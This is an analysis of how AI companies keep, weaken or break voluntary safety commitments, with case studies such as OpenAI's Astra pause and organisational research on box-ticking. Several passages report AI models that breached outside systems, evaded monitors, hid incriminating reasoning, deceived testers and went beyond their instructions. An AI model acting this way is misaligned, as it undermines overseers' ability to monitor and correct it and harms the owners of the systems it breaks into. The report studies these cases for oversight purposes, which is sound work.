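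OpenAI might have taken some of these steps without a framework. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the break-in had started a broader shift in how AI companies thought about scaling safely. The Trump administration was developing a process to evaluate models before release, and a White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the government about the delay. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to avoid a second break-in.

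An incident can evidently lead a company to pause training even if it hasn't promised to. Anthropic is a rough comparison because it had dropped its promise to pause in February. In mid-August, it said its most capable models wouldn't require a pause if it followed its own safeguards (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Yet by September 2 it too had paused some training after its models broke into outside systems (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

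The framework probably mattered most because it extended the precautions to a model that had not misbehaved. A worried evaluator could point to test results and a definition that OpenAI had published more than a year earlier, rather than having to argue that Astra was dangerous because other models had misbehaved. The chief executive, Sam Altman, also defended the slowdown as something the company had promised, writing that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outpaced safety.

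However, it isn't clear that anyone had to persuade OpenAI's leaders to slow down. The framework leaves the decision to Altman or a delegate, and OpenAI described the slowdown in three posts without saying who had recommended it or whether anyone had objected. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at the company, wrote that he was "proud that we are erring on the side of caution", as quoted by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*. If the leaders wanted to slow down from the start, the framework gave them a plan and safety staff didn't need leverage. The Safety Advisory Group's records might settle the question, but they are not public.

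OpenAI also followed the halt clause, at least in part, though it had little legal reason to. According to Not For Private Gain, the clause appears only in OpenAI's voluntary framework, not in the *Frontier Governance Framework* it wrote to satisfy the law. This is some evidence that a promise can influence a company even without the threat of a fine, although breaking this one in August 2026 would have been unusually embarrassing.

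### A rule for stopping a training run

These weeks left safety staff with an alert procedure that may outlast the pause. OpenAI's new monitoring system aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the run.

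Like an approval requirement, the rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed, so an engineer who gets an alert at 3 a.m. doesn't have to convince a vice president that the danger is real. It applies to reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and to all use of Astra with tools.

OpenAI adopted most of this system in response to the Hugging Face incident and has described it publicly, so its staff can now cite it as a commitment. But in that description, OpenAI says only that it expects the teams to pause, and doesn't explain what happens if a research manager tells them not to. The monitoring also uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run, so someone looking for savings will notice it.

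### The restricted release

OpenAI complied by releasing Astra with its most dangerous abilities restricted. The 2025 framework had already listed gradual release and access for trusted users as possible safeguards, so an advocate could propose both without inventing a new policy. The model went first to a limited set of organizations, and paying customers were due to get it within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work.

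The general version also had stronger defenses. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI accepted some commercial cost, warning customers that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

A compromise like this makes a safety finding easier for a product team to accept, because the team still gets to launch. Safety staff still need to know whether the safeguards were good enough, and OpenAI's own results were mixed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Transformer, a publication about AI, described Astra as a model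 that researchers couldn't understand or confidently control.

Someone who opposed the release could have cited the framework here too. It says the company's case for safety should hold up even if a model at this level is able to undermine its safeguards. OpenAI answered that Astra rarely seemed inclined to misbehave. In one set of difficult hacking tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did.

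Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that passing its tests did not establish that Astra was reliable in other settings. This doesn't show that the decision to launch was wrong. But the framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI's leaders decide what is sufficient. The commitment gave staff a strong argument for precautions, but a weaker one for refusing to release the model once they were in place.

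### The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October.

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said Astra 6.1 had done badly on alignment tests. It was more deceptive than earlier models and more likely to go beyond its instructions to complete a task. Safety staff therefore had specific results to show, and someone at OpenAI acted on them.

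The meaning of "the bar" is less clear. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI can argue that a model with dangerous abilities is safe partly because it stays within its instructions and shows little sign of deception. A model that gets worse on both counts weakens that argument. OpenAI had also said in August that it would require stronger evidence of alignment throughout training. These promises could explain the decision, but the company publicly cited the test results, not a particular clause or score.

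OpenAI may have had other reasons to cancel Astra's successor. Astra had been on sale for less than a month, so the company lost less by cancelling the successor than it would have by cancelling Astra. A deceptive model might also have annoyed customers. The company signed the White House accord the day after it confirmed the cancellation, when it had good political reasons to look careful.

Jackson gave OpenAI credit but called the decision "seemingly unilateral" and argued that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. Safety staff have a related reason to want OpenAI to publish the alignment scores a model would need before release. They could cite those scores the next time a model fell short and the launch mattered more.

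### Twitter's security staff and the consent order

The evidence of leverage is clearer at Twitter in late 2022, because staff there resisted a direct instruction from the person in charge. That May, the company had settled a privacy case with the US Federal Trade Commission, and the settlement put tight controls on how it handled users' data. Elon Musk bought the company in October and soon wanted to let selected writers investigate its past content decisions, a project that became known as the Twitter Files.

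Musk originally asked security employees to give some of the writers unrestricted access to the company's systems, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Almost Violated FTC Privacy Order Before Twitter Staff Stopped Him* (2024). Andrew Sayler, then director of security engineering, and Seth Wilson, another senior security official, said they declined to give one of the writers, Bari Weiss, direct access. They set up what Wilson called a "safer alternative", in which, the Sun Journal reported, employees looked things up in the systems for the writers.

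The commission's chair, Lina Khan, wrote in a February 2024 letter to House Republicans that staff were "right to be concerned" because Musk had told employees to do things that would have violated the order.

The staff had several advantages that most AI safety teams lack. The order was legally binding, and the commission was already investigating the company after a complaint from its former security chief. A breach could have cost Twitter millions of dollars and might have led to charges against individuals. (A court had convicted Uber's former security chief of covering up a hack.) Sayler and Wilson also ran the systems, so Musk needed people like them to carry out his instruction. An AI evaluator usually can't stop a launch by refusing to take part.

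They also gave Musk most of what he wanted. The writers got their material, and the company avoided giving outsiders unrestricted access to its users' data. If the staff had simply refused, Musk might have found someone else to give the writers access, since he was firing people quickly and about two-thirds of the company's employees left.

Twitter's launch of its new paid verification service is a useful comparison. Sayler said that Musk ignored the security team's warnings that people would use the service to impersonate others, which they then did. Damien Kieran, the former chief privacy officer, testified that the service launched without the privacy and security review required for most product updates. He resigned that November, as did the most senior cybersecurity officer and the head of compliance.

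So the same consent order, within a few months of the writers' case, didn't give staff enough power to stop a launch the owner badly wanted. The order may have helped more with the writers because the breach would have been so obvious, or because security staff controlled the access. One company's experience isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Khan's account may also be biased, because she was answering Republicans who accused her agency of harassing Twitter, and a story in which the order had protected users suited her. But the employees were interviewed under oath, and they themselves named the order as a concern. This is better evidence than most companies' descriptions of their own caution.

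### GPT-4o and a week of testing

A commitment to run tests may do little for staff if leaders have already chosen the launch date. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressured to rush the tests of GPT-4o, which the company had launched that May. According to people familiar with the matter, the company had invited employees to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release.

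The team responsible for the tests could cite both the 2023 White House pledge and the rule in OpenAI's first framework against releasing any model still rated above "medium" after safeguards.

Neither one protected the time the team needed. A member of the team told the newspaper that they had completed the evaluations in a week, but conceded that the schedule had been squeezed and that this wasn't the best way to do it. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners on safety but admitted that the launch had been stressful for staff.

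OpenAI's leaders had set the date, and the test results gave them no reason to move it. When the company published the results in August, it rated GPT-4o "medium", which the rule allowed. An evaluator who wanted two more weeks could have argued that rushed tests might miss something, but couldn't have pointed to a breach of the rule.

The case shows that the best time to invoke a promise to test is while managers are setting the schedule. By launch week, an advocate could only ask for a delay that the commitment's text didn't require. The commitment may still have helped, since without it OpenAI might not have run these tests at all, and the newspaper's sources would have had no promise to compare the launch with. The case doesn't show that GPT-4o was dangerous.

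OpenAI's 2025 framework tried to solve this problem mainly by relying more on automated tests that can keep up with frequent releases. It also lets the Safety Advisory Group ask for deeper tests, but it doesn't guarantee evaluators a minimum number of days. A clause giving them, say, ten working days with the final version of a model would let them object as soon as someone proposed a launch date that was too early.

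### Google and Project Maven

Staff can sometimes stop a project before there is any formal commitment to cite. In 2017 Google began working for Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. In a letter published by the *New York Times* in April 2018, thousands of employees asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and adopt a public policy that Google would never build technology for warfare.

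The letter appealed to the company's old motto, "Don't be evil", which is a very vague promise. The employees' leverage came from their numbers and skills. About a dozen resigned over the contract, and Google was competing hard for AI researchers, who could easily find work elsewhere. This fits the finding from university budgets that people gain power by controlling something the organization needs.

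In June, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that executives had decided not to renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A few days later, Google published its AI Principles, which included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. The employees didn't get everything they had asked for, because Google finished the existing contract and said it would keep working with the military in other areas.

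Google's AI principles can't explain its decision not to renew the Maven contract, since they came after it. If anything, the protest led Google to adopt the principles. Employees might also have won without invoking the motto "Don't be evil", and executives may have worried as much about bad press as about resignations.

A better test of the principles came that October, when Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its AI Principles. Employees who opposed the bid now had a published text to cite. But Google also said that parts of the contract were beyond its government certifications, and many people expected Amazon to win. It is easier for a company to keep a principle when it expects to lose the contract anyway. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in 2025.

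## Telling real change from box-ticking

When Google withdrew from the Pentagon's cloud contract, anyone could see the change, even if the reason was unclear. The effect of most work done under a safety commitment is harder to see. A company writes policies, appoints reviewers and completes assessments, and these look much the same whether or not they affect any launch. Safety advocates need to be able to tell the difference, because a process that changes nothing still takes up staff time and gives leaders an easy answer to anyone who asks them to do more.

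### Why policy and practice drift apart

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony*, gave the classic explanation of decoupling. They argued that organizations adopt many offices and procedures because society expects them to, whether or not these help with the work. For example, an employer puts up No Smoking signs even if nobody enforces them, because it could face a charge of negligence without them.

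General rules often fit the work badly, and enforcing them strictly would expose the mismatch. Organizations therefore keep the formal structure and let staff do the work in their own way. Managers delegate to professionals, keep goals vague and avoid collecting figures on results. Meyer and Rowan's examples include hospitals that try to ignore their cure rates. Inspection becomes a formality, and outsiders such as boards and accrediting agencies usually accept this.

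Box-ticking can happen without anyone lying. In Meyer and Rowan's account, a decoupled organization relies on the assumption that everyone is acting in good faith. At an AI company, the product manager may assume that the safety team tested the model properly, the safety team may assume that someone acted on the results, and the board may assume both. They might all miss that the results arrived after the launch decision.

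Meyer and Rowan expected box-ticking to be worst where outsiders can't easily judge the product. An employer can't inspect what a high school graduate learned as easily as a buyer can inspect a car. AI safety is more like education, since a model that causes no disaster may have been safe, or the company may have been lucky.

*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes two kinds of decoupling. It is policy–practice decoupling if a developer promises to test every model for help with biological weapons and then skips a test, and means–ends decoupling if it runs every test but the questions are too easy to reveal a dangerous ability.

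Bromley and Powell thought that means–ends decoupling was becoming more common and more damaging because organizations faced growing pressure to match their practices to their policies. They expected it to make organizations more complicated, keep them in constant reform and draw resources away from their main goals. Anthropic's eight revisions of its scaling policy in less than three years could be a sign of this. But its models also changed greatly in that time, and an unchanged policy might have worked worse.

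Fixing one kind of decoupling can worsen the other. Frank Wijen made this argument about sustainability standards in a 2014 paper, to which Haack and Schoeneborn replied in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?* (2014). Strict, uniform rules make companies do what a standard says, but leave less room to adapt when nobody fully understands what causes the harm. By Anthropic's own account, its old three-month testing deadline had this effect. So an advocate who wins a stricter rule still has to check whether following it makes the models safer.

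### Which companies follow through

Outside pressure seems better at producing formal programs than at changing everyday decisions. *Integrated and decoupled corporate social performance* (Weaver, Treviño and Cochran, 1999) used survey and archival data to study companies' ethics programs, and distinguished programs that a company integrates into its operations from those it can easily decouple. For instance, a code of conduct that employees sign once a year is easier to decouple from daily work than a rule that counts ethical conduct toward promotion.

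They expected outside pressure to encourage the easily decoupled kind and top managers' commitment to encourage both kinds, and the data generally supported this. So a pledge to a government may be enough to get a safety team a policy and an office, but the team will probably need an executive's support to make safety part of promotion decisions and launch approvals.

When a company doesn't follow through on a commitment, the reason matters. In *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational companies. They found that companies under identical pressure departed from their stated policies in different ways and for different reasons. Managers sometimes faked compliance when outsiders knew much less than they did. Practice could also drift away from policy without anyone planning it, if outsiders wanted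 conflicting things.

AI companies face both conditions, since outsiders see little of their internal testing, and governments, customers and investors want different things from them. Publishing more about the testing would help prevent faked compliance, but if conflicting demands are causing confusion, someone senior needs to decide which demand comes first. An advocate who mistakes that confusion for bad faith may also offend colleagues who would have helped.

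A company can satisfy one group of outsiders while neglecting another. Delmas and Toffel (2008) used survey and archival data on nearly 500 industrial facilities and found that managers under comparable pressures adopted different environmental practices, which satisfied different outsiders. A safety team should therefore ask whom a practice is meant to satisfy. For example, tests designed to reassure a bank's purchasing department may show that a model keeps data private without showing whether it can help an attacker.

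Certificates have a similar weakness. ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, requires a company to have certain procedures but doesn't limit how much it pollutes. Aravind and Christmann found in 2011 that certified facilities that implemented the standard poorly had worse environmental performance than those that implemented it well. A customer who saw only the certificate couldn't have told the two groups apart. The AI standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning would face the same problem if its auditors checked only that a developer had the right procedures.

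### When paperwork becomes proof

Courts can end up rewarding symbolic compliance. The sociologist Lauren Edelman called this process legal endogeneity, in which the companies a law regulates help determine what it means. A legislature passes a vague law, and employers respond with policies, training and complaint procedures. Their lawyers and personnel staff come to treat these as compliance, and eventually judges do too.

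*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more likely to infer from the mere presence of such structures that an employer hadn't discriminated. They did so most often when the employee had little power and when the case depended on something the judges couldn't observe, such as an employer's motives.

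*When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) describes a case in which an employee said she had been too afraid to use her company's harassment procedure. The procedure required her to complain first to her supervisor, the alleged harasser, and didn't promise to protect her from retaliation. The court acknowledged both facts but ruled for the employer, on the grounds that "any reasonable policy will do".

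By 1999, more than 35% of the district court opinions in the sample deferred to at least one structure in this way. In the appeals courts, the share rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s.

Krieger and colleagues also found that the employee's odds of winning anything were about two-thirds lower for each structure a judge accepted without scrutiny, and about 70% lower when a judge examined a structure and found it adequate. An unexamined policy therefore helped the employer almost as much as one that had passed scrutiny.

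Judges may have decided for the employer first and mentioned its policies afterward. Krieger and colleagues couldn't rule this out, but they had some evidence against it. The pattern held when they compared opinions by the same judge, and it was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favor employees. It also held in cases where the employer asked to win without a trial, even though judges at that stage aren't allowed to draw inferences in the employer's favor.

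AI safety has the same features that made judges defer: the laws are vague, and a court can't directly observe whether executives took a warning seriously. If courts come to accept a review board's existence as proof of reasonable care, a company's lawyers will have little reason to support a safety team that wants the board to do more. The earlier advice to take a widely adopted pledge to the lawyers is therefore less reliable, because the custom that sets the legal standard may itself be box-ticking.

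*Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) argued that privacy law was also turning into box-ticking. Waldman interviewed engineers, privacy professionals and executives at companies that sell compliance software. Eleven of 13 compliance professionals agreed with one executive's remark that "we document everything so we have a log when someone comes after us".

Regulators sometimes relied on this kind of evidence. The Federal Trade Commission's privacy assessments rested on statements by a company's own officers. According to Waldman, this let Facebook repeatedly mislead the commission in reports it owed under a 2011 order. The commission also cited privacy seals from TRUSTe, a certification company, as evidence of compliance, but later sued TRUSTe for skipping annual checks it had promised.

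Waldman's account is much gloomier than Bamberger and Mulligan's, but he also talked to engineers and software vendors, so both may be accurate. A chief executive can listen to the chief privacy officer while the company's products still collect too much data. Waldman also admitted that it was too early to measure how far courts would defer, since the main privacy laws were new.

His evidence is not a reason for safety staff to keep fewer records, because an evaluator whose warning leaders overruled will need one. But the contents matter, because completed checklists can only help the company defend itself, while a record of objections, rejected recommendations and reasons could one day embarrass it.

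### Climate targets that came due in 2020

Corporate climate targets are a rare case in which many voluntary promises reached their deadline at once. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) followed 1,041 companies that had set targets for cutting emissions by 2020. They looked for each company's result in its reports to CDP, a nonprofit that collects environmental disclosures, and in other sources.

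| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 | 60.8% |
| Missed the target | 88 | 8.5% |
| Never reported a result | 320 | 30.7% |

Among the 721 companies that reported a result, only 12% had missed their targets. The 320 that didn't report probably did worse. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* says researchers could estimate results for 117 of them that had promised to cut their total emissions, and 63% of those would have missed. If the same share applied to all 320, about 28% of the original companies would have missed their targets. That is a rough guess, because the 117 may not be typical.

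Silence didn't always mean failure. Some companies seem to have quietly dropped a target when they expected to miss it, while others replaced it with a more ambitious one for a later year. As a group, the silent companies cut their emissions by about as much as those that reported success.

Companies faced few consequences for missing a target. An earlier draft of the study, *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets* (2023), found that the media had covered only three of the 88 failures. CarbonCopy's *About 40% firms fail or disappear after announcing emissions reduction targets* reported that the study found no significant reaction in the stock market, the tone of news coverage, environmental ratings or shareholder resolutions. Announcing a target, by contrast, had improved both news coverage and ratings, so companies could get most of the benefit before doing any of the work.

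The six signers of the White House accord face a similar deadline on December 31, 2026. Anyone checking should start from the full list of signers and promised actions, and count separately the actions on which a company has said nothing. Starting from the companies' announcements would leave out any company that announces nothing.

### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure compliance with the Biden-era pledge. They covered all 16 companies that had signed by 2024, the original seven and nine that joined later. They broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole group settled the rest.

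The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. The original seven signers averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023. The gap resembles the one between early and late joiners in the Climate Challenge program, though most of the early AI signers also published a lot about their models.

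| Promise or item | Result | Why to be careful with it |
|---|---|---|
| Report what models can do | All 16 companies passed | Companies advertise this anyway |
| Label AI-generated sound and images | 92% on average | Many passed because they make no such models |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% on average | A program may exist but not clearly cover AI |
| Protect model weights | 17% on average | Publishing details could help thieves |
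| Empower trust and safety teams | Two of 16 companies passed | Companies rarely publish what authority a team has |

Of the eight promises, companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and 11 companies at zero. (The paper also gives the average as 22.9% in one place, but the companies' individual scores fit 17%.) A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company left its models unprotected, and a careful security team may have good reasons to say little. But each item under this promise was met by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed more without giving much away.

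The item on trust and safety teams matters most to safety staff. To pass, a company had to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Google and Inflection passed because their documents described safety assessments before launch and teams with a full range of tools for blocking malicious users. OpenAI and Anthropic failed, despite high overall scores.

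Inflection's pass also shows that a document can remain in place after the people it describes have left. Microsoft had hired most of the company's staff in March 2024, nine months before the cutoff date for evidence.

Some of the passes were also generous because companies got credit for a constructive step even if they did something contradictory elsewhere. Meta, for example, got credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Wang, Huang and colleagues defended this approach as the fairest way to score vague promises, but doubted whether promises so vague meant much.

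The scores also can't show what companies would have done without the pledge. Wang, Huang and colleagues recommended that signers publish a report within about six months, listing what they had done for each promise and whether they had changed anything because of it. A safety advocate could ask for the same list inside the company. If a team can't name one thing it did differently, the pledge has probably given it no leverage so far. Anthropic has a web page that matches its commitments to its actions, which at least makes gaps easier to find.

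### What outside ratings can detect

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, publishes a similar rating called the AI Safety Index. Outside experts grade leading developers using public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire. Of the seven companies in the July 2025 edition, Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. None got better than a D for its plans to keep much more powerful future AI under control.

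Graders who rate AI companies on safety will notice if a developer has no published safety framework or whistleblowing policy, and its safety team can use the low grade to ask for one. Graders can also compare companies, which helps staff whose executives care how they compare with rivals. But a published policy can earn credit even if nobody inside the company has read it, so ratings are better at finding companies that do nothing than at separating real programs from symbolic ones.

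The questionnaire helps only as far as companies answer honestly, and executives may dismiss a low grade because the institute wants stricter rules for their industry. Ratings can still help people put pressure on a company. Wang, Huang and colleagues cite Lauren Kogen's 2024 study of another index, which scores technology companies on users' rights. Kogen interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups and found that the index gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information they could use.

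Raters can avoid some of these problems by observing what companies do. *Digital Markets and Hidden Noncompliance* examined how more than 2,500 apps in the Spanish Google Play store responded after the European Court of Justice struck down an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States. The apps' privacy policies didn't match their data transfers, which suggests that studies based on self-reports understate how often companies break the rules.

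An outside tester can try to get past a released model's safeguards, and anyone can check whether a promised report appeared on time. Almost nobody outside the company can check training runs or models that only employees use. A rating based on released products could therefore improve while the company's riskiest work went unexamined.

### Can an empty promise become a real one?

Some researchers think symbolic compliance deserves more patience because a company may adopt a policy for show and later start to follow it, a process known as recoupling. Even Meyer and Rowan noted that people who keep showing confidence in a formal structure also commit themselves to making things work behind the scenes.

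Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert studied this possibility in a 2012 paper on the Equator Principles, under which banks promise to assess the social and environmental risks of large projects they finance. They argued that banks could become morally trapped by their own talk. Once a bank had described itself as responsible, it found it harder to reject the next demand for responsible conduct, so its commitment gradually grew.

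In 2005, Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui reported a related pattern among governments. In data on 153 countries from 1976 to 1999, ratifying human rights treaties did not by itself lead governments to treat people better, and some treated them worse. But governments with closer links to international civil society tended to improve. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui argued that even an empty promise gave activists something to use against the government that had made it.

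Public commitments can easily go unchecked. Companies boasted about their climate targets too, but hardly anyone asked about them in 2020. The treaties seem to have helped where organized groups kept asking, and Responsible Care, the chemical industry's program, became stricter after researchers published evidence against it.

A safety advocate who inherits a hollow review process may do better to use it than to denounce it at once, because it may already give its staff a place on the launch schedule, access to test results or a reason to write to the board. But the advocate needs a way to tell whether anything is improving. One option is to choose a measure and a deadline in advance, such as whether the next two major launches include a change that reviewers asked for. Without a deadline, an advocate can spend years waiting for the company to keep its promise.

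### What to count

A company is most likely to report how many reviews it completed, which reveals very little. In May 2025, NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments for new products and features. Product teams would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision from an AI system. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and would still have people review new and complex issues.

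If the plan worked as described, Meta could complete as many reviews as before while people examined only a tenth of them. That might be an improvement if the automated decisions were good and experts spent the saved time on harder cases. To find out, someone would have to have experienced reviewers assess a sample of the same products without seeing the automated decisions, then compare the results.

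The table lists more useful things to count. Most require access to internal records, so employees, board members and auditors can use them more easily than outside critics can.

| What to count | Where to find it | What would mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Launches that review changed, delayed or stopped | Review files and launch records | Trivial edits, or changes the product team had already planned |
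| Proposals dropped or redesigned before review | Early design documents and interviews with product staff | Projects that ended for commercial reasons |
| Recommendations that leaders rejected | Decision records and board papers | Staff no longer making recommendations they expect to lose |
| Days between the test results and the launch decision | Dates on reports and approvals | A report that arrived early and nobody read |
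| Staff and computing power for each model tested | Budgets and usage logs | Product work relabeled as safety work |
| Dangers that reviewers missed | Incident reports and repeat tests by other people | A lucky year, or repeat tests with the same blind spots |
| Promised goals with no reported result | Old versions of the company's web pages | Goals the company replaced with harder ones |

Most of these measures help detect policy–practice decoupling. The count of missed dangers is the main check on means–ends decoupling, because a team can have plenty of money, see every model early and change many launches while still looking for the wrong problem. This count is also the hardest to collect, since nobody records a danger that everyone missed until something goes wrong.

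### Three launches or forty

Suppose that two AI companies each reviewed 200 launches last year, and that reviewers changed three (1.5%) at company A and 40 (20%) at company B. (These figures are invented.) The 200 launches include only proposals that reached review, so company A's low rate doesn't necessarily mean that its reviews are a formality.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals at the start of the year | 260 | 210 |
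| Dropped before review on safety grounds | 40 | 2 |
| Dropped before review for other reasons | 20 | 8 |
| Reviewed | 200 | 200 |
| Changed by review | 3 | 40 |
| Of these, changes that reduced a serious risk | 3 | 8 |

At company A, product managers had learned which ideas the safety team would refuse, so they abandoned 40 of them early. Safety concerns stopped or substantially changed 43 of the company's 260 proposals, or about 17%. At company B, 32 of the 40 changes only altered the wording of a notice to users. Safety concerns made a serious difference to 10 of the company's 210 proposals, or about 5%.

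The low figure at company A could also mean, as it first seemed to, that the safety team had little effect. If all 60 abandoned proposals had failed for commercial reasons, the team would have affected three of 260, or about 1%. The review statistics would be the same either way, so an investigator would have to read the abandoned proposals and ask the people who wrote them why they stopped, preferably before those people knew which answer would help the safety team.

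A count of formal refusals also leaves out quieter influence, such as the way public reporting discouraged risky changes to safeguards at Anthropic. And it would miss any pressure on staff to judge models to be below a dangerous threshold, which would leave reviewers with fewer launches to object to.

Repeat reviews can help separate the two explanations. Suppose outside experts examine 20 of company A's approved launches, chosen at random, and find serious problems in eight. That would mean the original reviewers are missing a lot, whatever happened to the abandoned proposals. If the experts find none, that is encouraging but far from conclusive. Even if 10% of the approved launches had a serious problem, a sample of 20 would have about a 12% chance (0.9 to the power of 20) of including none of them.

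After seeing such figures, an executive may want to set a target, such as changing at least 10% of launches. The safety team should resist this, because reviewers could meet the target by asking for 20 new notices to users, and product managers could add a few obvious mistakes for reviewers to find.

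## When the company weakens or breaks its promise

An advocate who keeps careful records may find that the company is breaking its promise or has changed it. A change is often harder to deal with, because the advocate may have nothing left to cite.

| What happens | Example | What an advocate can still do |
|---|---|---|
| **Breach:** the company acts against a text that still applies | Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after its own deadline | Put the dates next to the clause |
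| **Quiet reinterpretation:** the text stays and its meaning shifts | Anthropic replaced tests named in its policy without amending the text | Ask for the new reading in writing, with a name on it |
| **Use of an escape clause** | A company lowers its safeguards because a rival has released a dangerous model | Ask for evidence that each condition is met |
| **Open revision:** the company publishes a weaker text | Google publishes new AI Principles without its pledge on weapons | Dispute the reasons and defend the clauses that remain |

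The advocate has the most leverage when the company plainly breaks its promise, because colleagues can compare the text with what happened. Quiet reinterpretation is harder to challenge. A manager can claim that the policy always meant this, few people notice, and the new reading becomes the precedent for the next model. Using an escape clause is more open than reinterpretation, because the company admits it is departing from its normal rule.

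Revising a commitment openly is more honest than revising it quietly, but it can leave staff with less leverage than a breach would. They gain only the date of the change, a published reason for it and a few weeks of outside attention.

### Three revisions

| | Google, February 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier promise | Not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms | To hold back risky models until safeguards were good enough | To pause if its safeguards were not ready |
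| Change | Removed the list of banned uses | May adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones | Dropped the implied pause, except in two narrow situations |
| What staff can still cite | A promise to proceed only where benefits substantially outweigh risks | Four conditions on any adjustment | Public goals and reports on risk |

All three companies partly justified the change by citing competitors. Two Google executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, wrote that democracies should lead in a global competition over AI. In 2019, a Google engineer who objected to a weapons contract could cite a ban, but since 2025 an engineer with the same objection has had to argue that the contract's benefits don't outweigh its risks, and the contract's supporters can dispute that judgment.

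Employees had pushed Google toward that ban in 2018, but they had no formal say when the company dropped it. Parul Koul, president of the Alphabet Workers Union, complained to *Wired* that Google had acted without input from its employees or the public. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that about 300 DeepMind staff in London were trying to unionize, partly because of the change.

OpenAI's clause gives staff more leverage. Before adjusting its safeguards, the company says it will confirm that the risk landscape has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also says it will keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. A safety researcher could insist on each of these conditions, though OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

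The clause has a weakness that no single company can fix. If several developers adopt similar wording, one careless release lets each of them drop to slightly above the careless company's level. Another careless release could then let them all drop further.

The similar clause in Anthropic's earlier policy depended on what a rival did, and would have required Anthropic to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Mowshowitz points out that the new policy allows Anthropic to be the first to pass the threshold.

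### Did Anthropic break its word?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. He defends the change on two grounds.

He thinks a bad commitment distorts judgment, as when he felt pressure to find models below the thresholds. He also thinks that when staff see a requirement as unreasonable, they try to follow its wording but not its purpose, and come to resent safety work in general. Often, safety-minded employees who have more useful work to do lose the most time.

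Karnofsky also argues that pausing alone wouldn't help. He describes a wide gray zone in which a company can't show that a model is safe but can't show that it is dangerous either. Anthropic adopted stronger safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of helping someone build a chemical or biological weapon was low. Nine months later, after paying for a large trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expected a company that stopped at that point to look alarmist and make it easier for its rivals to recruit and raise money.

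Karnofsky doesn't rule out a unilateral pause, but has little confidence that anyone can define the right conditions in advance. He also didn't want to wait until a threshold was close to change the promise, because rivals would then learn that a company can drop such promises as soon as they become inconvenient.

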